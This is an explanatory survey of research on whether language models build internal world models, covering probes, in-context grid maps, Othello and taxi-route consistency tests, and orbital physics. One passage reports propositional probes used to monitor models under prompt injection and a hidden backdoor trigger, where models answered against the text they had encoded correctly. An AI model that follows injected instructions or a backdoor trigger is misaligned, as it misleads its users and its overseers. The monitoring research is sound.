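A language model can learn where Norway is from its training text, but not which beaker in a new story is empty or which word is next to "apple" on a grid that a researcher has just filled at random. If the model's activations encode facts like these, the model must have derived them from the prompt, as it does with the task encoded in a task vector.

### Beakers and locked doors

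In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) tested whether BART and T5 represent the state of the situation a text describes. In both models, an encoder turns the whole text into one vector per token, and a decoder writes the continuation from these vectors. They fine-tuned both models on two kinds of text, training them only to continue each text. An Alchemy text lists the contents of several beakers, then gives instructions such as draining one beaker or pouring it into another. A TextWorld text records a player's moves in a game with keys, chests and doors.

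The probe tested one possible fact at a time. The researchers wrote each fact as a phrase, such as "the first beaker has 2 green", and averaged the encoder's vectors for it. A linear classifier compared this average with the vectors at the words that mention the object in the story, and labeled the fact true or false. In TextWorld it could also label a fact "unknown", since the player might not yet have opened a chest, for example. An object counted as correct only if the probe labeled every fact about it correctly.

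| Source of the answer | Alchemy, single beakers | Alchemy, whole situations | TextWorld, single objects or pairs | TextWorld, whole situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, pretrained and fine-tuned | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| T5, pretrained only | 74.1% | 4.3% | 94.3% | 38.9% |
| Best model fine-tuned without pretraining | 62.8% | 1.5% | 81.2% | 14.4% |
| Random weights | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
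| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |

The score for single beakers overstates how well the probe detects changes, because 62.7% of beakers end up as they began. Even if the probe got all of those right, it must also have identified the new contents of about a third of the beakers that changed. Most of the language model's ability to track the beakers' contents comes from pretraining on ordinary text.

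To test whether the models use this information, Li, Nye and Andreas made two texts with the same initial beakers. One ended by draining the first beaker and the other by draining the second. In the encoding of the first text, they replaced the vectors for the second beaker's description with those from the second text. No real text produced this mixture, which should represent two empty beakers. In 75.4% of cases, T5 then wrote an instruction compatible with both beakers being empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unedited texts. BART's figures were 57.7%, 20.4% and 16.1%.

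The edit moves the output in the predicted direction, so the decoder depends on these vectors. As the researchers point out, the edit doesn't show whether the models' ordinary mistakes come from a wrong state or from poor use of a correct one. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) examined such models' predictions instead of what a probe can decode, and got less favourable results. It concludes that the models either fail to capture the state or fail to use it.

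The design also relies on the encoders in BART and T5, which most current language models lack. These encoders let each token draw on later text, so the vectors at a beaker's first description can change when a later sentence empties the beaker. A model that reads only from left to right has to record the change at a later token. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B on texts about objects in seven boxes, and probes found no consistent record of all the boxes in the hidden state at the last token, whereas Othello-GPT holds the whole board in its hidden state at the latest move. Llama may store information about each box at the words that mention it and gather only what a question requires.

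### Binding names to properties

To represent the situation a text describes, a model has to encode which name belongs with which property, as well as which names and properties appear. For example, "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." contains the same names and professions as the version with the two jobs swapped. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, designed probes that decode these pairings. The probes first read names and properties from individual tokens, then bind them into propositions such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse).

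Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences. The probes also worked on short stories and Spanish text that gave the same kind of information, so they had probably not just learned the template. But the study used a fixed list of possible properties, so the result doesn't extend to everything a text might describe.

The probes were also tested in three settings where models give answers that contradict the text. These were prompt injection, in which a passage in the input is meant to redirect the model; a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave; and gender bias, which might lead a model to name Laura as the nurse. In all three, the decoded propositions still matched the text, so the models had encoded the facts correctly but something else determined their answers.

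### Familiar words on an unfamiliar grid

Greg's job is new information, but "nurse" keeps its usual meaning. In *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave familiar words a role unrelated to their meaning. They placed 16 words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a 4-by-4 grid, moved at random between neighbouring squares, and listed each word they reached. Llama 3.1 8B received only this list. In other tests, they arranged the words in a ring or a honeycomb.

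For each word, the researchers averaged the hidden states from its occurrences among the latest 50 words of the prompt. They plotted these averages along two principal components, the directions in which the averages varied most. With enough context, the points at layer 26 of 32 formed a grid. In the ring test, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, as their usual meanings would suggest, but on opposite sides at layer 26, matching their positions on the ring.

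The measure of fit is the Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ_(i,j) A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

Here h_i is the average state of word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar states. It is also zero if all words have the same state, so researchers often divide it by the same sum over all pairs.

If the states of four words in a row, "apple", "car", "bird" and "water", are the single numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3, the squared differences between neighbours add up to 3 and those between all pairs to 20, a ratio of 0.15. If "car" and "bird" exchange values, the neighbours' sum rises to 4 + 1 + 4 = 9 and the ratio to 0.45. The ratio averages 0.5 over random orders of the four values.

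Park and colleagues compared this energy with accuracy, which they measured as the total probability the model gave to valid neighbours of the current word. Accuracy improved slowly as the prompt grew, then much faster once the prompt passed a critical length. In every Llama and Gemma model they tried, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the fast phase. The critical length increased with the size of the grid, following a power law. The researchers liken this to percolation, in which random links between points suddenly produce one large connected cluster, but they call the analogy loose because their graphs were small.

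The days of the week were a harder test because they already form a circle in the model's activations. The researchers placed them on a ring in a scrambled order. The first two principal components still showed the usual order, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. Llama's predictions followed the usual order at first, then the new one once the prompt was long enough. The usual order accounted for more of the variation in the activations even when the predictions followed the new one, so a structure's prominence in the principal components is a poor guide to how much the model relies on it.

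### Copying as an alternative to a map

Continuing a walk doesn't require a map. A model can find an earlier occurrence of the current word and repeat a word that stood next to it, much as an induction head does. Park and colleagues calculated how well such copying would work. If there are n words and the prompt contains l of them, drawn at random, the current word has already occurred with probability

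p = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l

For 25 words, this is 87% after 50 draws. Llama's accuracy on a grid and a ring followed neither this curve nor one that requires two earlier occurrences. That rules out two idealised forms of copying, but not a copying mechanism that becomes reliable gradually. On the honeycomb, Llama was generally less accurate than both curves predict, so those scores are no evidence of anything beyond copying.

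The shape of the plots has a mathematical explanation. If the states minimise the energy without all becoming equal, their principal components are the patterns that change least between neighbours. For three words in a row, the pattern (1, 0, −1) has an energy of 1 per unit of squared length, compared with 3 for (1, −2, 1). The first pattern gives the words' positions in the row and matches the one that word counts produced for three towns along a road. Llama's first two components had cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.95 with the predicted patterns for the grid and the ring, and about 0.75 for the honeycomb. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) derives the effect from a general bias of language models towards slowly varying patterns. A map could therefore form as a by-product of processing a long prompt, whether or not the model uses it.

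An intervention gives some evidence that the model uses this structure. Park and colleagues changed the first two or three components of the latest word's state to match those of another word, then checked whether the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word.

| Layout | No change | Two components changed | Three components changed | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 20% | 61% | 77% | 17% |
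| Grid | 17% | 57% | 68% | 16% |
| Honeycomb | 7% | 30% | 42% | 6% |

The components influence the prediction. But every word has its own place in the layout, so giving "apple" the coordinates of "bird" may just make the model treat it as "bird" and copy what stood next to "bird" earlier. Separating the two explanations requires a question about the layout whose answer doesn't appear in the walk.

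### A grid the model can't use

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, devised such a test. They call a representation "deployable" if it helps cause the model's response, and "inert" if a researcher can decode it but the model doesn't use it. They studied Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and OLMo 2 with 13 billion, using lines and grids of 16 or 25 words.

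A first experiment changed only where the walk appeared in a chat. In one version, the walk began the model's own reply, and the model continued it directly. In the other, it was in the user's message, so several formatting tokens separated it from the answer. The models reliably named a neighbouring word in the first version but struggled in the second. Yet the words' hidden states matched the layout about equally well in both, if anything slightly better in the second.

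The main test adds a rule to the walk by pairing each of several words with the word two rows below it on the grid. The model must then give the partner of a new word. Partners are never adjacent in the walk, so copying a neighbour fails. The models got about 40% right on the 4-by-4 grid.

Even this figure is weak evidence that they used the grid. A 4-by-4 grid has eight such pairs, which together contain each of the 16 words once, and six of them appeared in the prompt. That leaves four words, one of which is the query, so a model that picked at random among the other three would be right a third of the time without any information about the layout.

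When Lepori and colleagues wrote out every word's coordinates in the prompt, some models exceeded 75% on the 4-by-4 grid, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. The hidden states of words matched the grid less well in the example pairs than in the walk. This suggests that the models had difficulty because the layout was only weakly present where they had to apply the rule.

Four models that write out their reasoning before they answer (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5) did better on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models had near-perfect scores when the prompt listed the coordinates. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they often but not always mentioned a grid of the right size. All four models are from 2025, so the scores don't show how current ones would do.

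Depth may be one cause, as Lepori and colleagues speculate that a model could use the layout better if it were available to earlier layers. In Llama, the grid was clear at layer 26 of 32. Later tokens can read it only in the remaining layers, which may be too few to apply a new rule. Othello-GPT has a similar limit when it computes the board. There is a comparable gap with tasks, since a probe can identify a task from states that usually can't trigger it.

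### Demonstrations from other worlds

In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues gave models the same kind of problem, preceded by up to 32 solved demonstrations. Each demonstration contained its own walk, example pairs and answer. The words were names of fruit, and every demonstration assigned them to the grid differently, so no answer could carry over. Lepori and colleagues had tried three demonstrations without success, but all three assigned the words to the grid in the same way.

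Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations in Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on three rectangular grids, a triangular one and a torus (a grid whose opposite edges join). The gains gradually levelled off. Demonstrations helped even when their layout differed from that of the final problem, and the researchers found improvements in nine models from seven families. Demonstrations could help a model use the layout better, but they could also teach it to pick a word that hasn't yet appeared in a pair. The researchers acknowledge that such elimination contributes to the gains.

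They also found gains in more practical tests, including choosing actions on unfamiliar websites, predicting legal Othello moves from a list of earlier moves, and solving ARC-AGI puzzles, where a model infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids. The researchers did not probe for the website's structure, the Othello board or the puzzle's rule here, so the gains may come from ordinary benefits of examples, such as learning the expected form of an answer. The ARC-AGI score was also lenient because it counted correct cells. Copying the input grid would have scored 51% on the first version of the benchmark and 57% on the second.

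The evidence about the mechanism comes from the fruit grids. Matsutani and colleagues trained a linear probe to map each word's hidden state h to a few coordinates, z = Wᵀh, and to predict whether words u and v are neighbours:

p = σ(β − ‖z_u − z_v‖²)

Here σ turns the score into a probability, and β sets the distance at which two words count as neighbours. The probe worked about equally well with any number of demonstrations, and the Dirichlet energy for the walk hardly changed. The models therefore encoded the layout about as well without demonstrations as with them, even though they usually failed to use it when they had none.

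The direction in which the activations encoded it did change. A probe trained on prompts with demonstrations failed on prompts without them. The researchers also measured the average shift of the words' states and found it nearly perpendicular to the directions that the probe used. This second finding means little by itself, because in the smallest model's space of 2,560 dimensions, a random vector typically makes an angle of about 88° with any given plane. Nor can a shift common to all the words explain the probe's failure, because it cancels out in z_u − z_v. The differences between words must themselves have changed direction.

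To test whether the model used what the probe had found, the researchers erased the probe's directions from the words in the final walk at every layer, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this 20 times. They measured how much more this lowered the probability of the correct answer than erasing the same number of random directions did. The difference was larger with demonstrations than without. With demonstrations, the model's representations of the words in the example pairs also matched the grid more closely, whereas Lepori and colleagues had found the grid degraded at those words. Attention in the middle and later layers also shifted from the pairs towards the walk.

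The larger loss is evidence that demonstrations make a model rely more on a layout it had already encoded, although the researchers say it still uses the layout only partially. Whether a model uses a representation therefore depends on the rest of the prompt. A model that fails to use a decodable map in one prompt may use an equally accurate one when the prompt first shows how to solve similar problems.

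## Testing whether the inner model is complete and consistent

A model can represent the current state accurately and use it for the next prediction without having a complete and consistent world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* proposes tests of whether two histories that lead to the same state also lead to the same predictions from then on, which probing the state at one moment doesn't show.

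### Nearly perfect predictions without a model

A common behavioural test checks whether a model's most probable next token is legal. A model that accepted exactly the legal tokens after every possible sequence would also accept exactly the legal sequences, so it would have recovered the rules. But a model can score almost perfectly on this test and still be far from recovering them.

The study's example is a variant of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. Any column that isn't full is a legal choice. A program that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 contains no information about the board. Yet on a board with 1,000 rows, its predictions are legal in more than 99% of positions, because columns rarely fill before the end of the game.

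In this game, two very different boards can allow the same next move, and even the same next hundred moves. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, guarantees that for any two distinct states, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other. That continuation may be long, so a test has to check sequences longer than one token.

### Compression and distinction on three states

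The new tests apply to any world that a deterministic finite automaton can describe. It has a finite set of states and a fixed rule that, for each state and token, either gives the next state or forbids the token. Let L_W(q) be the set of legal continuations from state q, and let L_m(s) be the set of continuations that the model accepts after the sequence s. The model accepts a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above a threshold (1% in the main tests).

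The compression test uses two sequences that reach the same state. The model passes if it accepts the same continuations after both. The distinction test uses sequences s₁ and s₂ that reach different states q₁ and q₂. Let B_W be the set of continuations that are legal from q₁ and become illegal from q₂ only at their last token. B_m is the corresponding set for the continuations that the model accepts. The scores are

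recall = |B_W ∩ (L_m(s₁) \ L_m(s₂))| / |B_W|

precision = |B_m ∩ (L_W(q₁) \ L_W(q₂))| / |B_m|

Recall is the share of the states' real differences that the model reproduces. Precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

A box that holds at most two balls has three states (zero, one or two balls). The move A adds a ball and is illegal when the box is full, while the move W (wait) is always legal. Suppose a model forbids A only if the last two moves were both A, and otherwise gives W a probability of 0.6 and A a probability of 0.4. Its most probable move is always W, so it scores 100% on the next-token test. The table shows whether the model accepts two more balls.

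| Moves so far | Balls in the box | Is AA legal next? | Does the model accept AA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, W | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| A, W | 1 | No | Yes |
| W, A | 1 | No | No |

The last two sequences, (W, A) and (A, W), reach the same state, but the model accepts AA only after (A, W), so it fails the compression test. The distinction test here compares an empty box with a box that holds one ball. AA is the only continuation of up to two moves that separates them. The model accepts AA after both (W, W) and (A, W), so recall for that pair is 0. For (W, W) and (W, A), recall and precision are both 1.

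Real models have too many continuations to check them all, so the researchers sampled 30 for each pair. In the compression test, the model fails a pair if any token in any sample falls below the threshold. This makes the test strict, especially for long continuations.

### Taxi rides through Manhattan

The main experiment used taxi trips in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way street segments. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as "N" or "SW". The researchers generated the routes in three ways: as shortest paths, as shortest paths on a map with randomly altered distances, and as random walks. They then trained GPT-2-style transformers to predict the next direction.

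On new pairs of origin and destination, between 96% and 99% of the models' routes were valid, and the model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time. The models also did well on the usual tests, but not on the new ones.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Probe accuracy for the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
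| Shortest paths | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest paths | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The researchers also drew the map that each model's routes imply. Their algorithm kept the real intersections and used real streets wherever a route was valid. When a route took an impossible turn, it added a false street, choosing the one that made the most of the following turns valid. Even for the model trained on random walks, the map had streets labelled northwest that headed east, and others that would need flyovers.

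Occasional errors might produce such a map even if the model's own map were correct. To check this, the researchers put random wrong turns into valid routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The resulting map was much closer to the real one. This is evidence against isolated random errors as the explanation, but not against the possibility that the model has a good map and sometimes tracks its position incorrectly, since those errors would not be random.

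Detours show the practical cost. As a model produced a route, the researchers sometimes replaced its chosen turn with a random legal one.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Altered shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest-path training routes average about 38 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, only about a third of routes that long would contain any detour. About a third of the routes failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route fail.

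### Random games and championship games

The same tests distinguish the two versions of Othello-GPT much more clearly than probes and next-move legality do. The compression test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two openings that reach the same board.

| Othello-GPT trained on | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games, no forced moves | Valid games, 10% random moves |
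|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% | 97% |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 100% | 5% |

The threshold may exaggerate the difference in compression. Random play makes all legal moves about equally likely, so their probabilities are well above 1%. Experts avoid bad moves, so a model of their games should give many legal moves a probability close to the threshold, where small differences decide whether a move counts as accepted. But the forced-move test has no such threshold and gives the same ranking.

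Variety in the training data probably explains much of this. Random games visit many positions that good players would avoid, so a model trained on them has to handle almost any legal board. The championship version also had far less training data, but the taxi models help to separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. The altered shortest paths contained about 14 times as many tokens as the plain ones, and the model trained on them had 1.5 billion parameters rather than 89 million, yet its compression was no better. Training the same large architecture on random walks raised the compression score to 0.50. The random walks also supplied almost three times as much data, but the first comparison makes it unlikely that quantity alone was responsible.

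The researchers found inconsistencies in general language models too. Given statements about how three people are seated, GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle. But when two sets of statements left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further statements could be true, so its compression score was only 0.21. The best of the eight models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, scored 0.53. These models reasoned in words before answering, so a mistake in that reasoning could also cause a failure.

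### A good map and a lost driver

The taxi models behaved inconsistently, and the researchers concluded that these models were far from recovering the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the model trained on random walks and argue instead that it has an accurate map and uses it, but sometimes loses track of its position.

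Each intersection's vector was the model's average activation there, minus the overall average. On new rides, the nearest vector matched the taxi's current intersection 99.7% of the time. To test whether the model uses these vectors, the researchers chose two intersections that were each one move from the destination but required different moves. They then subtracted the vector for the taxi's real position from the model's activation and added the vector for the other intersection. The model chose the right move for the other intersection in 93% of cases, compared with 8% when they used random intersections' vectors.

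They tested whether the model represents streets by adding an intersection's vector, giving the model a legal move, and recording which intersection's vector grew most. That intersection was the correct next one for 76.6% of streets, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3%. This is good evidence that the model represents how intersections connect, but it is less complete than the evidence for the intersections themselves.

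The failures arise partly because the vectors overlap. The model has 4,516 intersection vectors in a hidden state of 1,600 numbers, and 90% of their variation lies in 244 dimensions. When the signal for the real position is weak, the vector of a wrong intersection can become stronger, and the model may choose a move that is legal only there. This happens mostly in situations that training rarely covers. In the rides used to reconstruct the map, the destination was typically 32 moves away at the start, compared with 9 in training. States at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 from the destination made up 5.4% of these rides but only 0.1% of the training data.

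Beckmann and colleagues also question what the compression test measures. They examined 146 pairs of routes in which both routes end at the same intersection. The intersection decoded from the model's activations was correct at the end of both routes in every pair, even though the model failed the test on 94 pairs. When they moved the destination farther away but kept the routes fixed, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, while the decoded intersection was still correct in 99.8% of cases. The score therefore depends heavily on how difficult the rest of the ride is.

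In a final intervention, adding the vector for the correct intersection after every move raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, the share of successful rides under frequent detours from 63.1% to 71.9%, and compression from 0.52 to 0.69. These gains support the explanation that the model loses track of its position, but more than a quarter of the rides with detours still failed. Even if the model's map is accurate, the original test was not wrong, because the model did behave differently after two routes to the same place.

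The defence applies only to the model trained on random walks. In the model trained on shortest paths, the same method reliably identified just 12.7% of intersections, and a probe predicted the next intersection correctly for 23.5% of the legal moves tested. That model seems to lack much of the map itself.

### Extrapolating from a new task

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* tests how a model generalises when it learns something new. Limited data never determine a single answer for unseen cases, so every learning system has an inductive bias, a tendency to extrapolate in some ways rather than others. A model that has learned a world's states should extrapolate according to those states. The researchers call their test an inductive-bias probe, although it examines the model's predictions after fine-tuning, not its activations.

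For worlds with finitely many states, they assign each state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the model on 100 labelled sequences. They repeat this with 100 different datasets. Let φ(x) be the state that sequence x reaches, and let m_D(x) be the model's answer after fine-tuning on dataset D. The two scores are

respecting states = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

distinguishing states = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

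The scores for respecting states and for distinguishing them are both rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. In the box example, the sequences "A, W" and "W, A" should always receive the same answer. A model that always answers 1 would respect states perfectly but fail to distinguish them.

On a line with five positions, a transformer trained to predict legal moves scored 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. On Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, although 99.9% of its top predictions were legal moves. In a separate test, a model fine-tuned to output the whole board often produced boards that contained errors but still allowed exactly the right next moves. The model had therefore recovered enough of the board for its original task.

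### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical law

The orbital experiment applies the same idea to physics. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were excellent, with an R² above 0.9999. Newton's laws describe such a system by the positions, velocities and masses of its bodies, and the force between a planet and its sun is

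F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on simple functions of Newton's variables, it extrapolated poorly. It also predicted poor force vectors for our own solar system after fine-tuning on 1% of the true ones.

They then fine-tuned the model on the size of the force in about 9,000 systems and described its predictions using symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. Five samples of predictions gave five different meaningless formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). A simple method that looked up the most similar true states recovered Newton's law from all five samples, so the task was possible.

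The researchers infer that the model behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. This inference goes further than the evidence. All the samples came from one fine-tuned model's predictions, and a search for formulas can give unrelated results whenever it fits inaccurate predictions. The experiment clearly shows that the model did not extrapolate by Newton's law, but it does not show that the model had several laws of its own.

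The force is also hard to predict for a model trained on orbits. In the simulations, each sun is at least 500 times as heavy as its planets, so a planet's mass barely affects its path, but the force is proportional to that mass. The researchers reduced this problem by including two known forces from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it failed in much the same way.

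### Kepler's model and Newton's

The simulated planets don't affect one another, so each follows an ellipse. A model that works out the ellipse can predict the planet's path without representing any force, as Kepler did before Newton. Failing the force test therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a coherent account of orbits.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause in how the original model received its data. Its input format divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token and a random starting vector. The starting vectors therefore carried no information about which positions were close together, and the model had to learn this. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the trained token vectors with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit became four blurred clouds. Without accurate positions, a model can't compute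 the distance that Newton's law requires.

In small models trained on sine waves, they found that the probe's error follows

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 D^(−1.15) V^(1.33)

where D is the number of training tokens and V the number of intervals. Doubling V therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the error the same. Using continuous coordinates avoids the problem, but small errors then accumulate as the model predicts from its own output. Liu and colleagues reduced this by adding noise to the positions in training, after which continuous coordinates worked better than tokens at every amount of data they tried.

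The number of earlier positions available to the model then determined which account of orbits it learned. With many positions it fitted an ellipse, and with only the most recent ones it developed a representation of force. The reason is visible in an approximate form of Newton's equation for short time steps Δt:

r_(i+1) ≈ 2r_i − r_(i−1) + a_i Δt²

The next position depends on the last two and on the acceleration a_i, which gravity determines. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse without knowing the force, so the model has to find the acceleration. But the idealised orbits all have the same strength of gravity, so they can't show whether a model learns how force depends on mass. Restricting the model to recent positions also builds in an assumption about physics that the original transformer was not given.

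### Does fine-tuning reveal what a model already has?

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a poor result may reflect how the model learned the new task rather than what it represented before. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* defends the method by arguing that people use foundation models by adapting them to new tasks, so how they extrapolate matters more than what a probe can decode. That is a good reason to measure extrapolation, but fine-tuning makes the result a weaker test of the model's existing representations.

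The study's Othello results show the difference. An untrained transformer, fine-tuned on the same random labels, scored 0.71 for respecting states and 0.84 for distinguishing them. The trained model did no better at respecting states and worse at distinguishing them (0.62). But training helped much more on new tasks naturally connected to the board. The trained model correctly identified which colour had more discs in 95.6% of cases, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one.

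Random labels may put a model with a good board representation at a disadvantage. If the model represents each square separately, it will tend to give similar boards similar answers. This helps with counting discs but counts as a failure to distinguish states on the probe. The amount of fine-tuning data also affects the scores. When the trained transformer was fine-tuned on 10 examples instead of 500, its score for distinguishing states fell from 0.85 to 0.36, while its score for respecting them rose from 0.58 to 0.86. Because the scores reflect both the model and a small training set, they are hard to attribute to the model alone.

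A model that tends to group states by their legal moves can also have a detailed map. In the taxi model, the vectors for intersections that allow the same moves lie close together, but the model can still tell them apart. Beckmann and colleagues argue that this grouping makes the model more robust, because when it confuses two such intersections, its next move is usually still legal.

### Training for consistency

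A theorem by Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, states when ordinary training should make a model keep two states of the world apart. Let W be the state of the world, X the model's encoding of it, C the context and Y the next token. The lowest loss that a given encoding allows is

H(Y | C, W) + I(Y; W | C, X)

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even when the state is known. The second is the information about the next token that the encoding loses. It is zero exactly when the states the encoding merges give the same next-token probabilities in essentially all training contexts. A model can therefore be optimal in training and still fail in a new context where merged states give different probabilities. For example, if every training sequence for the box ended after two moves, a model could treat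 zero balls and one ball as the same state without increasing its training loss, and the mistake would appear only in longer sequences.

Besides using more varied data, another remedy is to change what the model has to predict. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* trained taxi models on shortest paths to predict several future tokens at once. This should make the representations of histories that share a future more similar, but it can also create illegal shortcuts. For example, the training data might contain the paths A → C → E and B → D → E. Because C and D both lead to E, learning to predict two steps ahead also strengthened the step from A to D in a small linear model, even though that step never occurs in the data.

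To discourage such shortcuts, the researchers made the model's prediction for a later step match the hidden state it reaches after following the real path. The improvements were small, and distinction precision got worse. With eight predicted tokens and this correction, compression rose from 0.11 to 0.14 and the share of valid routes with 1% detours rose from 69% to 73%, while distinction precision fell from 0.36 to 0.29.

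*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) adds the requirement that the current hidden state, h_t, and the next token be enough to predict the next hidden state, h_(t+1). An ordinary transformer needn't summarise the past in one state, as a recurrent network must, because it can look back at every earlier token. The paper trains a small additional network to predict h_(t+1). If these predictions and the next-token predictions are both perfect, h_t must contain everything relevant to the future, because one can predict a token from it, use both to compute the next hidden state, and repeat until the sequence ends. The additional network isn't needed after training.

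Beckmann and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training in two smaller taxi models, both trained on random walks. With the method, a probe's accuracy at predicting the next intersection rose from 81.9% to 94.8%, so it clearly improved the representation of streets. Behaviour changed much less. Compression rose from 0.52 to 0.56, and success under frequent detours rose from 77.5% to 78.5%. The original large model handled detours worse than the ordinary small one, succeeding in 63.1% of rides, even though their maps were of similar quality. It also lost its position about three times as often.
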